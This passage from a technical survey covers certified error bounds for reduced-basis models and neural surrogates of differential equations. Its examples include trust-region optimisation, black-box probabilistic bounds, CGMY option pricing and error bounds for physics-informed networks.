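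Suppose that this fraction is 20 percent and the optimiser has to get below an objective of 10. At one input, the reduced model predicts 3 with an error bound of 4. That input lies outside the trust region, so the optimiser has to stop before reaching it. Inside the region, it finds a candidate with a predicted value of 8 and a bound of 1. The true value is at most 9, so the program accepts the candidate. If the prediction were 9.5 with the same bound, the true value could be between 8.5 and 10.5. The program would then solve the full model at that input, add the solution to the basis and compare again. If the true value were 10.3, it would reject the candidate and shrink the region.

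The program extends the basis at each accepted candidate too, so the reduced model becomes accurate along the optimiser's path without having to be accurate everywhere. When the method stops, the slope of the full model's objective is close to zero, except where a limit on the inputs blocks further progress. The stopping point may be only a local minimum. The method is also not guaranteed to stop, because it could keep rejecting candidates forever.

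Later work improved the reduced model as well as the search. *A non-conforming dual approach for adaptive Trust-Region Reduced Basis approximation* (2020), by Keil and colleagues, uses separate bases for the solution and for the adjoint, a second equation whose solution gives the slope of the objective. The reduced objective then needs a correction term, which *Adaptive Reduced Basis Methods for Multiscale Problems and Large-scale PDE-constrained Optimization* (2022) discusses in detail. *Adaptive Reduced Basis Trust Region Methods for Parabolic Inverse Problems* (2025) applies trust regions to finding unknown coefficients from measurements.

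Klein and Ohlberger add a learned surrogate to the trust-region method. They derive an error bound for the surrogate's objective but leave it out of their algorithm because computing it takes much longer than evaluating the surrogate. Most steps therefore come from the surrogate and have no guarantee. At regular intervals, the program checks the current input with the reduced model's bound, and it uses only the reduced and full models to accept or reject a candidate. The optimiser may briefly leave the trust region between checks, but a wrong prediction from the surrogate cannot by itself get a candidate accepted.

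Their formulas also show that the surrogate's bound would often be much looser than the reduced model's. For the reduced model, the bound on the objective multiplies the bound on the solution by the residual of the adjoint, and both are small. For the surrogate, it multiplies the bound on the solution by the size of the solution. If the small quantities are 0.01 and all other factors are 1, the reduced model's bound is 0.0002 and the surrogate's is about 0.03. Using the looser bound could make the program extend the basis when it only needed to retrain the surrogate.

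Klein and Ohlberger tested the method on a heating problem with two unknown conductivities, 10,151 mesh points and 10,000 time steps. They report that it outperformed existing reduced-model methods. They chose a kernel model because deep networks need more data and don't reliably reproduce their training points. *Application of Deep Kernel Models for Certified and Adaptive RB-ML-ROM Surrogate Modeling* (2023) had already tried combining kernels with deep networks in the original hierarchy.

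### Learning the error bound from a black box

All these programs need the full model's equations to compute the residual. Commercial simulation software often hides its equations, although users can still run it. Uy and Peherstorfer (2020), in *Probabilistic error estimation for non-intrusive reduced models learned from data*, learn both the reduced model and its error bound from such runs. They assume that each time step has the form

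w_{k+1} = A w_k + B g_{k+1},

where w is the full state, g contains the known inputs, and A and B are fixed but unknown matrices.

The program starts the simulation from a combination of basis functions, runs it for one step and replaces the result with the closest combination of basis functions. It restarts the simulation from that combination and does the same after every step. In an ordinary run, parts of the solution outside the basis would influence later steps. Replacing the result at each step removes them, so the recorded states follow the reduced model exactly, and a least-squares fit recovers its matrices.

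The residual is what the program discards at each step. Its squared length is a quadratic function of the reduced state and the inputs, so a second least-squares fit can recover the function's coefficients. With eight basis functions and one input, the function has 45 coefficients, so the fit needs at least 45 time steps of data. After that, the program can compute the residual's length for any new prediction without running the full simulation.

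It still needs to know how much the full model can amplify a residual over time. If the initial state is exact, the bound after k steps is

‖error‖ ≤ ‖A^{k−1}‖ ‖r₁‖ + ‖A^{k−2}‖ ‖r₂‖ + … + ‖r_k‖,

where ‖A^j‖ is the largest factor by which j steps can stretch a state. If the user knows that no step can stretch a state, the error is at most the sum of the residuals, and this bound is certain. Otherwise the program starts the simulation from random states without any input and takes the largest length it observes after j steps as its limit on ‖A^j‖.

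This limit is too low only if every random state contains little of the most amplified direction. For one random state, the chance of this is at most 68 percent. For 25 independent states, it is at most 0.68²⁵, or about 0.00007. Over 500 time steps, the chance that the random states give any limit that is too low is therefore at most 3.6 percent. If all the limits are valid, the error bound holds for every later query, including inputs unlike the training data.

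The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The full model is linear, its matrices don't change with time, and it comes from a parabolic equation such as heat conduction.
- The user can choose the initial states and inputs of the simulation, including random states that may be physically unrealistic. Recorded measurements from a real object are not enough.
- The data are exact and varied enough for both least-squares fits to have a unique solution.

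For a heated rod with 133 unknowns, Uy and Peherstorfer recovered the same reduced model and residuals as a method with access to the equations, up to numerical error. The probabilistic bound was of the same order of magnitude as the conventional one. In a two-dimensional flow problem with 1,121 unknowns and 50,000 time steps, 40 random states were enough for the bound to hold with a probability of at least 98.8 percent.

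Nonlinear models are harder to certify. *Interpretable and flexible non-intrusive reduced-order models using reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves an error bound for nonlinear reduced models learned from data, but evaluating the bound requires the full model's equations and their derivatives. The paper leaves a version for black-box simulations to future work.

*Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) certifies the stability of its reduced models but not their accuracy. Their solutions provably stay bounded but can still be far from the full model's. The method learns a probability distribution over quadratic reduced models and restricts it to those with this guarantee. In one test, 23 percent of the models drawn without the restriction diverged before the end of the simulation, and none of the certified ones did.

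*Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models* (2026) applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to choose error margins that keep the average of a chosen loss, such as the failure rate, below a set level. The method can work with a nonlinear black-box model, but the standard guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. An optimiser breaks this assumption because it chooses inputs based on the surrogate's predictions.

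## Option prices under a jump process

In *Symbol-Based Residual Certification of Reduced and Neural Surrogates for Tempered-Fractional CGMY Pricing*, Damircheli (2026) uses one error bound to judge a reduced model and several neural networks that price the same stock options. At a tolerance of one cent, the reduced model passes and every network fails.

### A stock price made of jumps

A European put option gives its holder the right to sell a stock on a fixed date at a fixed price, the strike. The classical Black–Scholes model assumes that the stock price moves continuously, and it underestimates how often large moves happen. The CGMY model, named after Carr, Geman, Madan and Yor, builds the price from jumps instead. Jumps of size x in the logarithm of the price occur at a rate proportional to

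C exp(−Mx) / x^(1+Y) upwards and C exp(−Gx) / x^(1+Y) downwards.

*Lévy-Driven Option Pricing without a Riskless Asset* (2025) explains that C sets the overall level of jump activity, G and M determine how quickly downward and upward jumps, respectively, become rarer as they get larger, and Y determines how many tiny jumps there are. With G = 2 and M = 5, a downward jump of size 0.2 is about 1.8 times as frequent as an upward one. With Y = 1.5, tiny jumps become almost six times as frequent each time their size halves, so infinitely many occur in any period. *Option Pricing under Stochastic Volatility and Jumps* (2026) requires M to exceed 1, because large upward jumps could otherwise make the expected stock price infinite.

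The option's value V depends on the logarithm of the stock price and on the time τ left until the fixed date. It satisfies

∂V/∂τ + A V = 0,

where A combines the jumps, a steady drift and discounting at the interest rate r. At τ = 0, V is the option's payoff. Because the stock can jump from any price to any other, the value at one price depends on the values at all the others. The full model's matrix therefore has almost no zero entries, unlike the matrix for heat conduction, where only neighbouring mesh points interact.

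### The one-cent tolerance

Damircheli fixed the strike at $100 and varied six inputs: the four jump parameters, the interest rate (1 to 10 percent) and the time to the fixed date (0.1 to 1 year). The permitted input ranges form a box. To choose the mesh, he compared the full model's prices with prices from an accurate Fourier method at five stock prices between $80 and $120. The two difficult corners of the box have a short time to the fixed date and little jump activity.

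| Mesh cells | Worst error, 30 test queries | Worst error, two difficult corners |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.6 cents | 78 cents |
| 256 | 0.28 cents | 20 cents |
| 512 | 0.11 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 1,024 | 0.16 cents | 0.24 cents |

He chose 1,024 cells and 240 time steps. With only 60 steps, the finest mesh was off by as much as 4.6 cents.

The error bound limits the overall error across the range of stock prices. The error at any of the five test prices can be up to 8.44 times as large, so to guarantee that it stays within one cent, the tolerance on the bound must be 0.01/8.44, or 0.00118. This tolerance covers only the surrogate gap. If the discretisation error measured in the table is included, an accepted price could differ from the Fourier price by about 1.24 cents.

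The Fourier method also makes this more of a test case than a practical need. In *A B-Spline Galerkin Method for Option Pricing* (2026), Damircheli calls such methods extremely efficient for European options. They are less suited to American options, which the holder can exercise early. His timings compare the reduced model with his own full model, not with the Fourier method.

### The interest rate as the stability constant

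For the electromagnetic cavity, the successive constraint method needed thousands of eigenvalue computations to find a lower limit on the stability constant. Here a short calculation replaces them. The pricing equation treats all positions on the logarithmic price axis alike, so A multiplies a wave of frequency ξ by a single complex number A(ξ), called the symbol. The imaginary part of the symbol shifts the wave, and the real part makes it decay. Damircheli shows that the real part is

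The real part of A(ξ) is r + C (I_G + I_M), where I_a = ∫ (1 − cos ξx) exp(−ax) x^(−1−Y) dx over all x > 0.

Since 1 − cos ξx is never negative, the jumps can only add to the decay. Every wave therefore decays at least at the interest rate r, so r is a proven lower bound on the stability constant. The same argument covers the discretised equation, whose symbol is a weighted sum of values of A(ξ). An earlier version of the work checked 459 input combinations numerically instead.

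The shortcut depends on this uniformity. If the rate of jumps depended on the current stock price, A would mix waves of different frequencies, so one formula per frequency would no longer be enough.

For the error over time, Damircheli proves that

(error at any step)² ≤ (initial error)² + Δτ × (sum of ρ · S⁻¹ρ over all steps),

where ρ is the residual at a step, Δτ the length of a step and S the symmetric part of the full model's matrix. Replacing S by its smallest eigenvalue would give a simpler bound, but with an interest rate of 1 percent it could multiply every residual by ten. S⁻¹ reserves the large factors for the slowly decaying waves.

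Such a bound also doesn't cover errors in the full model itself, as the earlier version shows. Its matrices were 31 to 41 percent off because it kept only the main term of the sum that gives their entries. A residual computed with them would have measured the distance to the wrong full model. When Damircheli used the corrected matrices to check a network trained on that version, the network failed the error-bound check at every tolerance he tried.

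### Empirical interpolation

A fast reduced model, like the successive constraint method, needs the inputs to appear only as multipliers of fixed terms, which the program can reduce in advance. The pricing equation doesn't have this form because its symbol contains powers such as (G + iξ)^Y, which no finite sum of fixed terms can reproduce for all G and Y.

Barrault, Maday and colleagues (2004), in *An ‘empirical interpolation’ method*, proposed replacing such a function with a weighted sum of stored examples of it. The algorithm selects a few input values and stores the function for each. For a new input, it chooses the weights so that the sum equals the function at a set of selected points, one for each stored example.

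Take the function x^Y for x between 0 and 1 and Y between 1 and 2. Suppose the algorithm starts with the example x. This is largest at x = 1, which becomes the first interpolation point. The worst-approximated function is then x². Subtracting the multiple of x that matches it at the first point leaves x² − x, which is largest in size at x = 0.5, the second point. For Y = 1.5, the weights must satisfy

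a + b = 1 and 0.5a + 0.25b = 0.354,

so x^1.5 ≈ 0.414x + 0.586x². The error is zero at both points and less than 0.018 everywhere else. Further examples and points reduce it.

The error bound has to include this error. Suppose the full model is 2.00u = 1 and the approximate equation is 2.01u = 1. The approximate equation's solution, 0.4975, leaves no residual in that equation but leaves a residual of 0.005 in the full model. This residual equals the coefficient error, 0.01, times the size of the solution. Damircheli likewise multiplies the largest interpolation error by the size of the computed solution, divides by the square root of the stability constant, and adds the result to the residual at every step.

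Tiny interpolation errors matter because a fine mesh makes the matrix entries large. On a mesh of 512 cells, 29 interpolation terms reproduced the matrix to better than one part in a billion, but the interpolation error still added as much as 0.00043 to the error bound, about a quarter of the one-cent tolerance on that mesh. With 37 terms, it added at most 0.000004. For the final mesh, he used 36 terms, which kept the addition below a tenth of the tolerance.

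Eftang, Grepl and Patera (2010) point out in *A posteriori error bounds for the empirical interpolation method* that the method's original error estimate was often accurate but not a guaranteed upper bound. To get a guaranteed bound, they compute the interpolation error exactly at a finite set of inputs and use known limits on the function's derivatives to bound how much the error can grow between them. In their tests, the bound was typically about ten times the true error, but it stopped improving once they had added enough terms to the interpolation.

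Damircheli's task is easier because he interpolates a function of only one variable, the frequency. For each query, the program evaluates the interpolation error at 161 frequencies and adds a margin for the gaps between them, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. Because the program checks each query separately, the check also works for inputs outside the range used to choose the examples.

### Three bounds for each query

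The program can compute the error bound in three ways, and it moves to a slower one only when the faster one leaves the result undecided:

1. The reduced bound uses the interpolated equations and data prepared in advance. The time it takes doesn't depend on the mesh, but it is about four times as large as the tightest bound.
2. The banded bound uses the exact matrix to compute the residual. It then replaces S with a simpler matrix whose few nonzero entries lie near the diagonal. This matrix is never larger than S, so the bound can only grow, typically by a factor of two.
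3. The exact bound uses S itself and requires an iterative solution at every time step.

The first stage can also reject an answer, because it computes a lower limit on the exact bound. If that limit is above the tolerance, no later stage could accept the answer, so the program solves the full model, starting from the rejected answer, and checks the new result.

For example, if the exact bound is 0.0005, the reduced bound is about 0.002, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.00118. The banded bound is about 0.001, which is within the tolerance, so the program accepts the answer at the second stage.

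Damircheli built the reduced model by proper orthogonal decomposition from 800 full solutions and tested it on 30 new queries.

| Basis functions | Median true error | Accepted at stage 1 | Accepted at stage 2 | Accepted at stage 3 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00031 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 56 | 0.00006 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.000017 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.0000007 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

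With 48 basis functions, the median error is already about a quarter of the tolerance, but even the exact bound is about 12 times the true error, so every answer is rejected. As with the electromagnetic cavity, adding basis functions makes up for the loose bound.

A full solution takes 259 milliseconds, and the banded bound adds about 16 milliseconds, or 6 percent. The reduced model with 80 functions takes 8.3 milliseconds including its bound, about 3 percent of the time for a full solution. Using the banded bound for every query would therefore have taken longer than the whole reduced calculation.

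The first stage settled 99.8 percent of 10,000 random queries without using the full model's equations. The program corrected only about seven answers with the full model. Preparation took about 1,530 seconds, so the reduced model saves time only after roughly 6,100 queries. For all 10,000, it cuts the total time from about 2,600 seconds to 1,620, including preparation.

### Good answers outside the training range

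A false accept is an accepted answer whose true error exceeds the tolerance. Damircheli had full solutions for 150 queries inside the box and found no false accepts among them. The theorem rules out false accepts, so these comparisons mainly test the program. He had no full solutions for the 10,000 timed queries, so those test only speed.

He then tried 264 queries outside the box, with C up to 2, G down to 0.5, M up to 15 and Y between 0.9 and 1.95. The program skips the first stage for these queries, because that stage's prepared data cover only the box. The reduced model with 80 functions was still within the tolerance on 210 of them. The exact bound accepted 193 of those 210 answers and rejected the other 17, along with all 54 inaccurate ones.

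Rejecting every input outside the training range would also have avoided false accepts, but it would have discarded all 210 good answers. The model failed most often for Y above 1.8, where half of its 36 answers were outside the tolerance.

"Within the tolerance" here means close to the full model. Damircheli measured the discretisation error only inside the box and at its corners, so an accepted price outside the box could differ from the exact solution of the pricing equation by more than a cent or so.

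### What remains unproven

Even inside the box, no theorem gives a numerical bound on the discretisation error. The evidence about its size is the comparison with Fourier prices on 32 input combinations.

Some constants in the bound also lack a complete proof. To find the smallest and largest values of the symbol, Damircheli evaluates it on a fine grid and adds a margin based on its slope at the ends of each grid cell. The slope could be steeper inside a cell, so the margin may be too small. Interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed ranges instead of single numbers, would complete the proof.

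Rounding errors are a further problem. The residual of an accurate answer is only about 10⁻⁸ of the terms that nearly cancel to produce it. The usual method computes the residual's squared length from the squares of those terms, so the result is about 10⁻¹⁶ of those squares, about the size of the rounding error in double-precision arithmetic. *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator* (2012) avoids much of this loss of accuracy by computing the bound from its values at selected inputs. Damircheli uses a matrix factorisation that avoids the squares and adds an allowance for rounding. The allowance is an assumption about the arithmetic, since he doesn't rigorously bound the rounding errors.

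The modelling gap is much larger than any of these. When Damircheli fitted the CGMY model to S&P 500 options in his companion paper, the error in implied volatility was about two percentage points in the better cases. Implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula gives the observed price. For a one-year option with the stock and strike both at $100, a two-point error changes the price by roughly 80 cents.

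Damircheli proves a similar error bound for American options but hasn't tested it. *Reduced basis methods for pricing options with the Black-Scholes and Heston model* (2014) had already analysed the errors of reduced models for European and American options, using price models without jumps.

### Why the neural networks failed

The networks receive the six inputs and predict the weights of 48 basis functions. The standard version predicts every weight at each of the 240 time steps, or 11,520 numbers. A second version combines 23 fixed patterns in time, so it predicts only 1,104 numbers. Damircheli trained some networks only to match the correct weights and others also to reduce the error bound. The table gives median results on the 30 test queries for networks trained on 4,000 full solutions.

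| Source of the weights | True error | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, trained on weights only | 0.082 | 12.2 |
| Standard network, trained on weights and bound | 0.46 | 1.26 |
| Network with time patterns, trained on weights and bound | 0.014–0.016 | 0.054–0.058 |
| Best fit to the full solution | 0.00033 | 0.0032 |
| Tolerance | 0.00118 | 0.00118 |

The smallest error bound for the networks is 46 times the tolerance. Their true errors are 12 to 14 times the tolerance, so their answers are too inaccurate, though the bounds overstate the error.

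Damircheli attributes the failure to a conflict between accuracy and smoothness in time. The residual includes the change between consecutive steps divided by the step length, so it magnifies small fluctuations. For a single unknown with a stability constant of 0.05, followed for a year in 240 steps, an error that rises steadily from 0 to 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.005. If the error instead alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, it changes by 0.002 at each step, which gives a residual of 0.002 × 240 = 0.48 and a bound of about 2.1. Even single-precision rounding produced a bound of around 0.001, so he had to run the networks in double precision.

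Training on the bound made the standard network's predictions smoother and cut the bound tenfold, but the true error rose more than fivefold. Choosing among trained networks by their bounds has the same effect, because a user who doesn't know the true errors would choose the smoother, less accurate network. The fixed time patterns largely avoid this conflict because they rule out rapid fluctuations from the start.

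This explanation fits the results, but the failure depends heavily on these particular networks. Changing only the form of the output reduced the bound by a factor of more than 20, and increasing the training data from 800 to 4,000 solutions had already reduced it by a factor of four. All the networks were of one basic type, with three hidden layers of 256 units, and their training had not converged. Damircheli argues that longer training could not close such a large gap, but did not test this.

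Using 48 basis functions also made it practically impossible for the networks to pass. Even the best fit to the full solution has an error bound of 0.0032, almost three times the tolerance, so a network that predicted the weights of that fit perfectly would still have failed. The reduced model fails with 48 functions too, and passes reliably only with more. Damircheli rightly notes that the basis doesn't explain most of the networks' error, but a fair test of whether a network can pass would need a larger basis.

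Other networks have worked with a reduced basis, including the one for the heated building and those in the cardiac ablation study described later. In the option study, the fallback kept every answer within the tolerance, but a query that started from a network's prediction took 7 percent longer than solving the full model directly. Damircheli leaves open whether a better architecture, more data or a different training loss would close the gap.

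## Neural networks trained on a residual that bounds their error

Damircheli trained some of his option-pricing networks both to match stored solutions and to reduce the error bound. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, can learn without stored solutions. It takes a position and a time as input and returns the value of the solution there. Because the network is a smooth formula, a program can compute its derivatives exactly and put them into the differential equation. The training loss is the average squared residual at a set of sample points, plus penalties for missing the boundary and initial values.

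A PINN usually solves a single problem, so a new source or shape requires new training. A neural operator learns the map from a problem's inputs, such as a conductivity field, to the whole solution, so one training run serves many queries. DeepONet and the Fourier neural operator are well-known examples. Engineers usually train neural operators on full-model solutions but can also train them on the residual.

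### A small loss with a large error

For the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, a network with error e has residual −e″. Engineers often care about the energy error, the square root of ∫ (e′)² dx, because heat flow and stress depend on the gradient of the solution. Two possible errors show how badly the usual loss can rank answers.

| Error | Energy error | Integral of the squared residual |
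|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sin(πx) | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 sin(100πx) | 0.022 | 49 |

The second answer has a tenth of the energy error but a hundred times the loss. The residual contains two derivatives of the error and the energy only one, so the loss gives too much weight to rapid oscillations. The norm used earlier for resonant waves, called the dual norm, corrects this. It is the largest value of |∫ r v dx| / ‖v′‖ over all test functions v. It divides the residual of the nth wave by nπ, and for this equation it equals the energy error.

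Here a small integral of the squared residual at least guarantees a small energy error, because ‖e′‖ ≤ ‖r‖/π. A small boundary penalty doesn't guarantee this. Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2025), in *Variationally correct operator learning*, point out that typical losses measure the residual inside the domain in too strong a norm and boundary errors in too weak a norm. For example, suppose the error on the unit square satisfies the equation without a source, is zero on three sides and equals 0.01 sin(1000πx) on the fourth. The residual inside is zero and the integral of the squared boundary error is only 0.00005, but the squared energy error is 0.16, over 3,000 times as large.

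Sampling adds another problem. On the interval, the error sin(10πx) has the residual 100π² sin(10πx), which is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. If the loss is sampled at these eleven points, it is zero even though the error reaches 1. Random points make such a coincidence unlikely, but they don't rule out a large residual between them.

### Bounding the error over time

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, bound the error of any approximate solution of a linear equation ∂u/∂t = A u. If R(t) is the residual at time t and R₀ the error in the initial state, then

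‖error at time t‖ ≤ M exp(ωt) ‖R₀‖ + ∫₀ᵗ M exp(ω(t − s)) ‖R(s)‖ ds.

As in Black and colleagues' bound for shifted basis functions, the constants M and ω limit a disturbance after time t to M exp(ωt) times its original size. An ordinary squared integral is a suitable measure of the residual because the bound uses the same measure for the error and does not cover the error's gradient.

The formula assumes that the network meets the boundary conditions exactly. Multiplying the network's output by x(1 − x) ensures this for zero boundary values on the interval [0, 1].

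In their first test, Hillebrecht and Unger trained a network with four hidden layers of ten units on the heat equation with a conductivity of 0.2. Its initial error was at most 0.0029, and its average residual was 0.023. Heat conduction never amplifies a disturbance, so M = 1 and ω = 0 are valid constants. With both ends of the rod held at zero, disturbances also decay, and ω = −π²/5, or about −1.97, is valid too. This value reduced the bound by a factor of 2.25 at the final time of 0.5. With a constant residual of 0.023, the bound for ω = 0 would keep rising by 0.023 per unit of time, while the bound for the negative ω would never exceed 0.012.

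They also trained a network on a pattern drifting across a square, using times up to 4. The bound still held at time 8 and stayed the same order of magnitude as the true error. For an incompressible flow, the bound was about 100 times the true error, and they note that it is no longer guaranteed because the network conserves the fluid's volume only approximately.

Hillebrecht and Unger's last example is the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes waves. To find M, they simulated random initial states and measured a growth factor of 164. This gives only a lower limit on M, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. No finite M exists for the norm they used, which combines the sizes of u and its rate of change. A quarter of a period after a standing wave cos(nπx) is released from rest, its rate of change is about nπ times its original height. This factor is 314 for n = 100 and grows without limit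 as n increases. They also mention a norm based on the wave's energy, which would have given a proven constant, M = 1.

*Prediction error certification for PINNs* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2025) extends the bound to networks that don't match the boundary values exactly. Hillebrecht and Unger construct a function on the whole domain that equals the error at the boundary, subtract it from the total error, and treat the effect of the subtraction as an additional source. For example, if a network is off by b(t) at the right end of a rod, x = 1, they can subtract b(t) x. Heat conduction leaves this straight line unchanged, but the line's rate of change over time, b′(t) x, acts as a source. The bound therefore depends on how fast the boundary error changes, and they suggest adding that rate to the training loss.

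The new bound depends on M, ω and two constants that describe how boundary errors spread inwards. Hillebrecht and Unger prove that all four can be approximated on ever finer meshes. They report that the bound agreed closely with the error for a heat equation and held for slow viscous flow around a cylinder. But a constant computed on any single mesh can be smaller than the value it approaches as the mesh is refined, and without a bound on that difference, the result is an error estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

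### Computing the dual norm

Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, treat the network as a black box and compute the dual norm of its residual. Their bounds are

c ‖r‖ ≤ ‖u − û‖ ≤ C ‖r‖,

where C is 1 divided by the inf-sup constant, and c is 1 divided by the largest factor by which the equation can magnify an error. The dual norm comes from an auxiliary problem: solve −Δφ = r, with φ = 0 on the boundary, and take the size of the gradient of φ. The symbol Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives in all directions.

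If the original equation is −Δu = f, then φ is exactly the network's error, so computing the bound takes as much work as solving the equation. For harder equations, such as those with a current, the auxiliary problem is simpler than the original, but solving it still requires a mesh of the domain, which many PINN users want to avoid.

Ernst and colleagues therefore solve the auxiliary problem on a square that contains the domain. Every test function on the domain, extended by zero, is also a test function on the square, so the norm on the square is at least as large as the norm on the domain. Penalizing gradients outside the domain removes most of the excess. A simple shape inside the domain has fewer test functions, so it gives a lower bound on the error.

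They tested the method on three problems:

- For −Δu = f on a disc, they used a small PINN trained on 4,096 points. Without the penalty, the upper bound was about 100 times the true error. Strengthening the penalty brought it as close to the error as they wished.
- The second domain was a square with a notch whose angle varied. They trained a network on full-model solutions for five angles and tested it on nine. The penalty reduced the overestimate from a factor of about ten to almost nothing. Computing the upper bound took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.013 seconds for a prediction and 927 seconds for training.
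- The third was a time-dependent problem on a domain shaped like Arkansas. Even a reference calculation on the exact domain gave an upper bound about 70 times the true error, because of the constants in the inequality. The rectangle around the domain added little to this.

The theorem gives a guaranteed bound, but the program solves the auxiliary problem on a finite mesh, which can represent only some of the test functions. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the computed value for the notched square was up to 20 percent below the reference. The shortfall was 0.8 percent with 512 cells per side and disappeared with 1,024, but the reference was also computed on a mesh that fine.

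*Neural network approximation in discrete dual norms with adaptive test spaces* (2026) uses a dual norm as the training loss, and the same difficulty arises. The paper shows that a finite set of test functions gives only a lower bound on the error. For instance, with the test functions sin(πx) to sin(9πx), an error of sin(10πx) again produces a loss of zero.

A reduced model's certificate avoids this problem because it bounds the distance to the full model, which has only finitely many test functions. Ernst and colleagues bound the distance to the exact solution, so a rigorous version of their calculation would also include the discretisation error.

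### Losses that bound the error from both sides

Bachmayr, Dahmen and Oster call a loss variationally correct if it always lies between two fixed multiples of the squared error:

c² ‖u − û‖² ≤ loss ≤ C² ‖u − û‖².

The norm has to suit the equation, and the same constants have to work for every permitted input. Qiu and colleagues construct such losses by rewriting the equation so that it contains only first derivatives. The network then predicts the gradient σ as well as u. For −u″ = f, the two equations are σ = u′ and σ′ = −f, and the loss is

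∫ (σ̂ − û′)² dx + ∫ (σ̂′ + f)² dx.

The constants for this example follow from a short calculation. Let e be the error in u and s the error in σ, so that the loss is ‖s − e′‖² + ‖s′‖². Expanding the first square gives a cross term −2∫ s e′ dx, which integration by parts turns into 2∫ s′ e dx. Since e is zero at both ends, ‖e‖ is at most ‖e′‖/π, so the cross term is at most (‖s′‖² + ‖e′‖²)/π in size. Therefore

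0.68 E² ≤ loss ≤ 1.32 E², where E² = ‖e′‖² + ‖s‖² + ‖s′‖².

A loss of 0.0001 means that E lies between 0.0087 and 0.0121. Computing the loss requires only ordinary integrals, without solving an auxiliary problem. However, E includes the error in σ′, so a network with an accurate û can still have a large loss if its σ̂ fluctuates.

In two or three dimensions, the flow of heat out of one mesh cell must match the flow into the next, and an unrestricted network doesn't guarantee this. Qiu and colleagues therefore have their neural operator predict the weights of stored basis functions for both fields. The basis is built from full-model solutions whose flows match, so every weighted sum of the basis functions has matching flows too. Adding a known function to the operator's output enforces the boundary conditions without penalties. Training on the residual doesn't require any more full-model solutions.

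Qiu and colleagues tested this reduced basis neural operator on diffusion and elasticity problems. They report that the loss was a tight error estimator and that the operator was more accurate in the natural norm than two standard alternatives. A user can also compute the loss for each new answer. If a value of c has been proven, the inequality then gives a guaranteed bound on that answer's error. Like any fixed basis, this one works better for diffusion than for moving fronts.

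### Functional majorants

A functional majorant also uses a second field, but it works for any approximate solution, however it was trained. For −u″ = f, any function y gives the bound

‖u′ − û′‖ ≤ ‖û′ − y‖ + C_F ‖y′ + f‖.

Here y is a guess at the gradient of the exact solution. The first term measures the difference between y and the network's gradient, and the second measures how far y is from balancing the source. The Friedrichs constant C_F is the smallest number for which ‖w‖ ≤ C_F ‖w′‖ for every function w that vanishes at both ends. For an interval of length 1, it is 1/π. If the conductivity varies, the bound also involves its smallest value.

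Take f = 1, for which the exact solution is x(1 − x)/2, and suppose that a network predicts 0.12 sin(πx). Its energy error is 0.040. The bound depends on y:

| Choice of y | First term | Second term | Bound | Bound ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| û′ | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 3.5 |
| 0.98(0.5 − x) | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 − x | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 1 |

The first row uses only the network's prediction, and its bound is the usual PINN residual divided by π. With a separate guess that is 2 percent off, the bound overestimates the error by 8 percent instead of by a factor of 3.5.

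In *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (2024), Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets train networks to produce the additional field y. A later method, Astral, trains PINNs with the majorant as the loss. A poorly trained y makes the bound looser, but the bound stays valid as long as the program computes its integrals correctly.

A careless choice of y can make the majorant useless, even for an accurate solution. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) shows this for the electric field around a cardiac ablation electrode. The domain is 100 mm high, which gives a proven Friedrichs constant of 100/π, or 31.8 mm. Dovelos obtained y by averaging the current between neighbouring mesh cells of an accurate solution. The first term was about 0.000015, but the second was about 3,100, compared with a total field size of 0.10. Two nanometre-wide cells at the edge of the electrode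 caused 99 percent of the squared imbalance.

If y balances the source exactly, the second term disappears and the Friedrichs constant is no longer needed. The cardiac ablation certificate described later uses such a field.

### From samples to proven integrals

All these bounds contain integrals, which programs usually estimate from values at sample points. If the samples miss a narrow peak, the computed bound can be smaller than the error. This is less of a problem for functions that are polynomials on each mesh cell, such as those of the reduced basis neural operator. If the source and the material coefficients are polynomials too, a program can compute the integrals exactly, apart from rounding. For an ordinary network, proving the bound requires a limit on how much the function can vary between samples.

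Hillebrecht and Unger provide such a limit for the integral over time. With n equal steps, the trapezoidal rule adds an error of at most

M exp(ωt) K t³ / (12n²),

where K limits the second derivative of exp(−ωs) ‖R(s)‖. Doubling the number of steps cuts this error to a quarter. However, the user has to prove a value for K, and the formula assumes that the integrals over space are already correct or overestimated.

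In the notched-square example, Ernst and colleagues found that using a coarse sampling rule for the penalty term instead of a much finer one changed the result by only about one part in ten thousand. This suggests that the sampling error is small there, but it isn't a proof, because both rules could miss the same feature.

Interval arithmetic can supply the missing limits because it evaluates a function on a whole range of inputs at once. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, it places x² between 0.16 and 0.36, and therefore x − x² between 0.04 and 0.44. That range is guaranteed to contain the true range, 0.24 to 0.25, but it is far too wide because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

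Splitting the interval narrows the computed range. A Taylor model instead represents the function as a polynomial plus a guaranteed bound on the remainder. Writing x = 0.5 + h turns x − x² into 0.25 − h², which gives the correct range without splitting.

Dovelos describes several recent methods that make the integrals or error bounds of neural networks rigorous:

- Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) combine proven limits on the integration error with energy estimates. Their algorithms can verify a network regardless of how it was trained.
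- Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) enclose a network's values on boxes that they refine where necessary, which gives guaranteed norms.
- Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) use interval arithmetic to turn error bounds for networks that solve ordinary differential equations into proofs that a computer can check.
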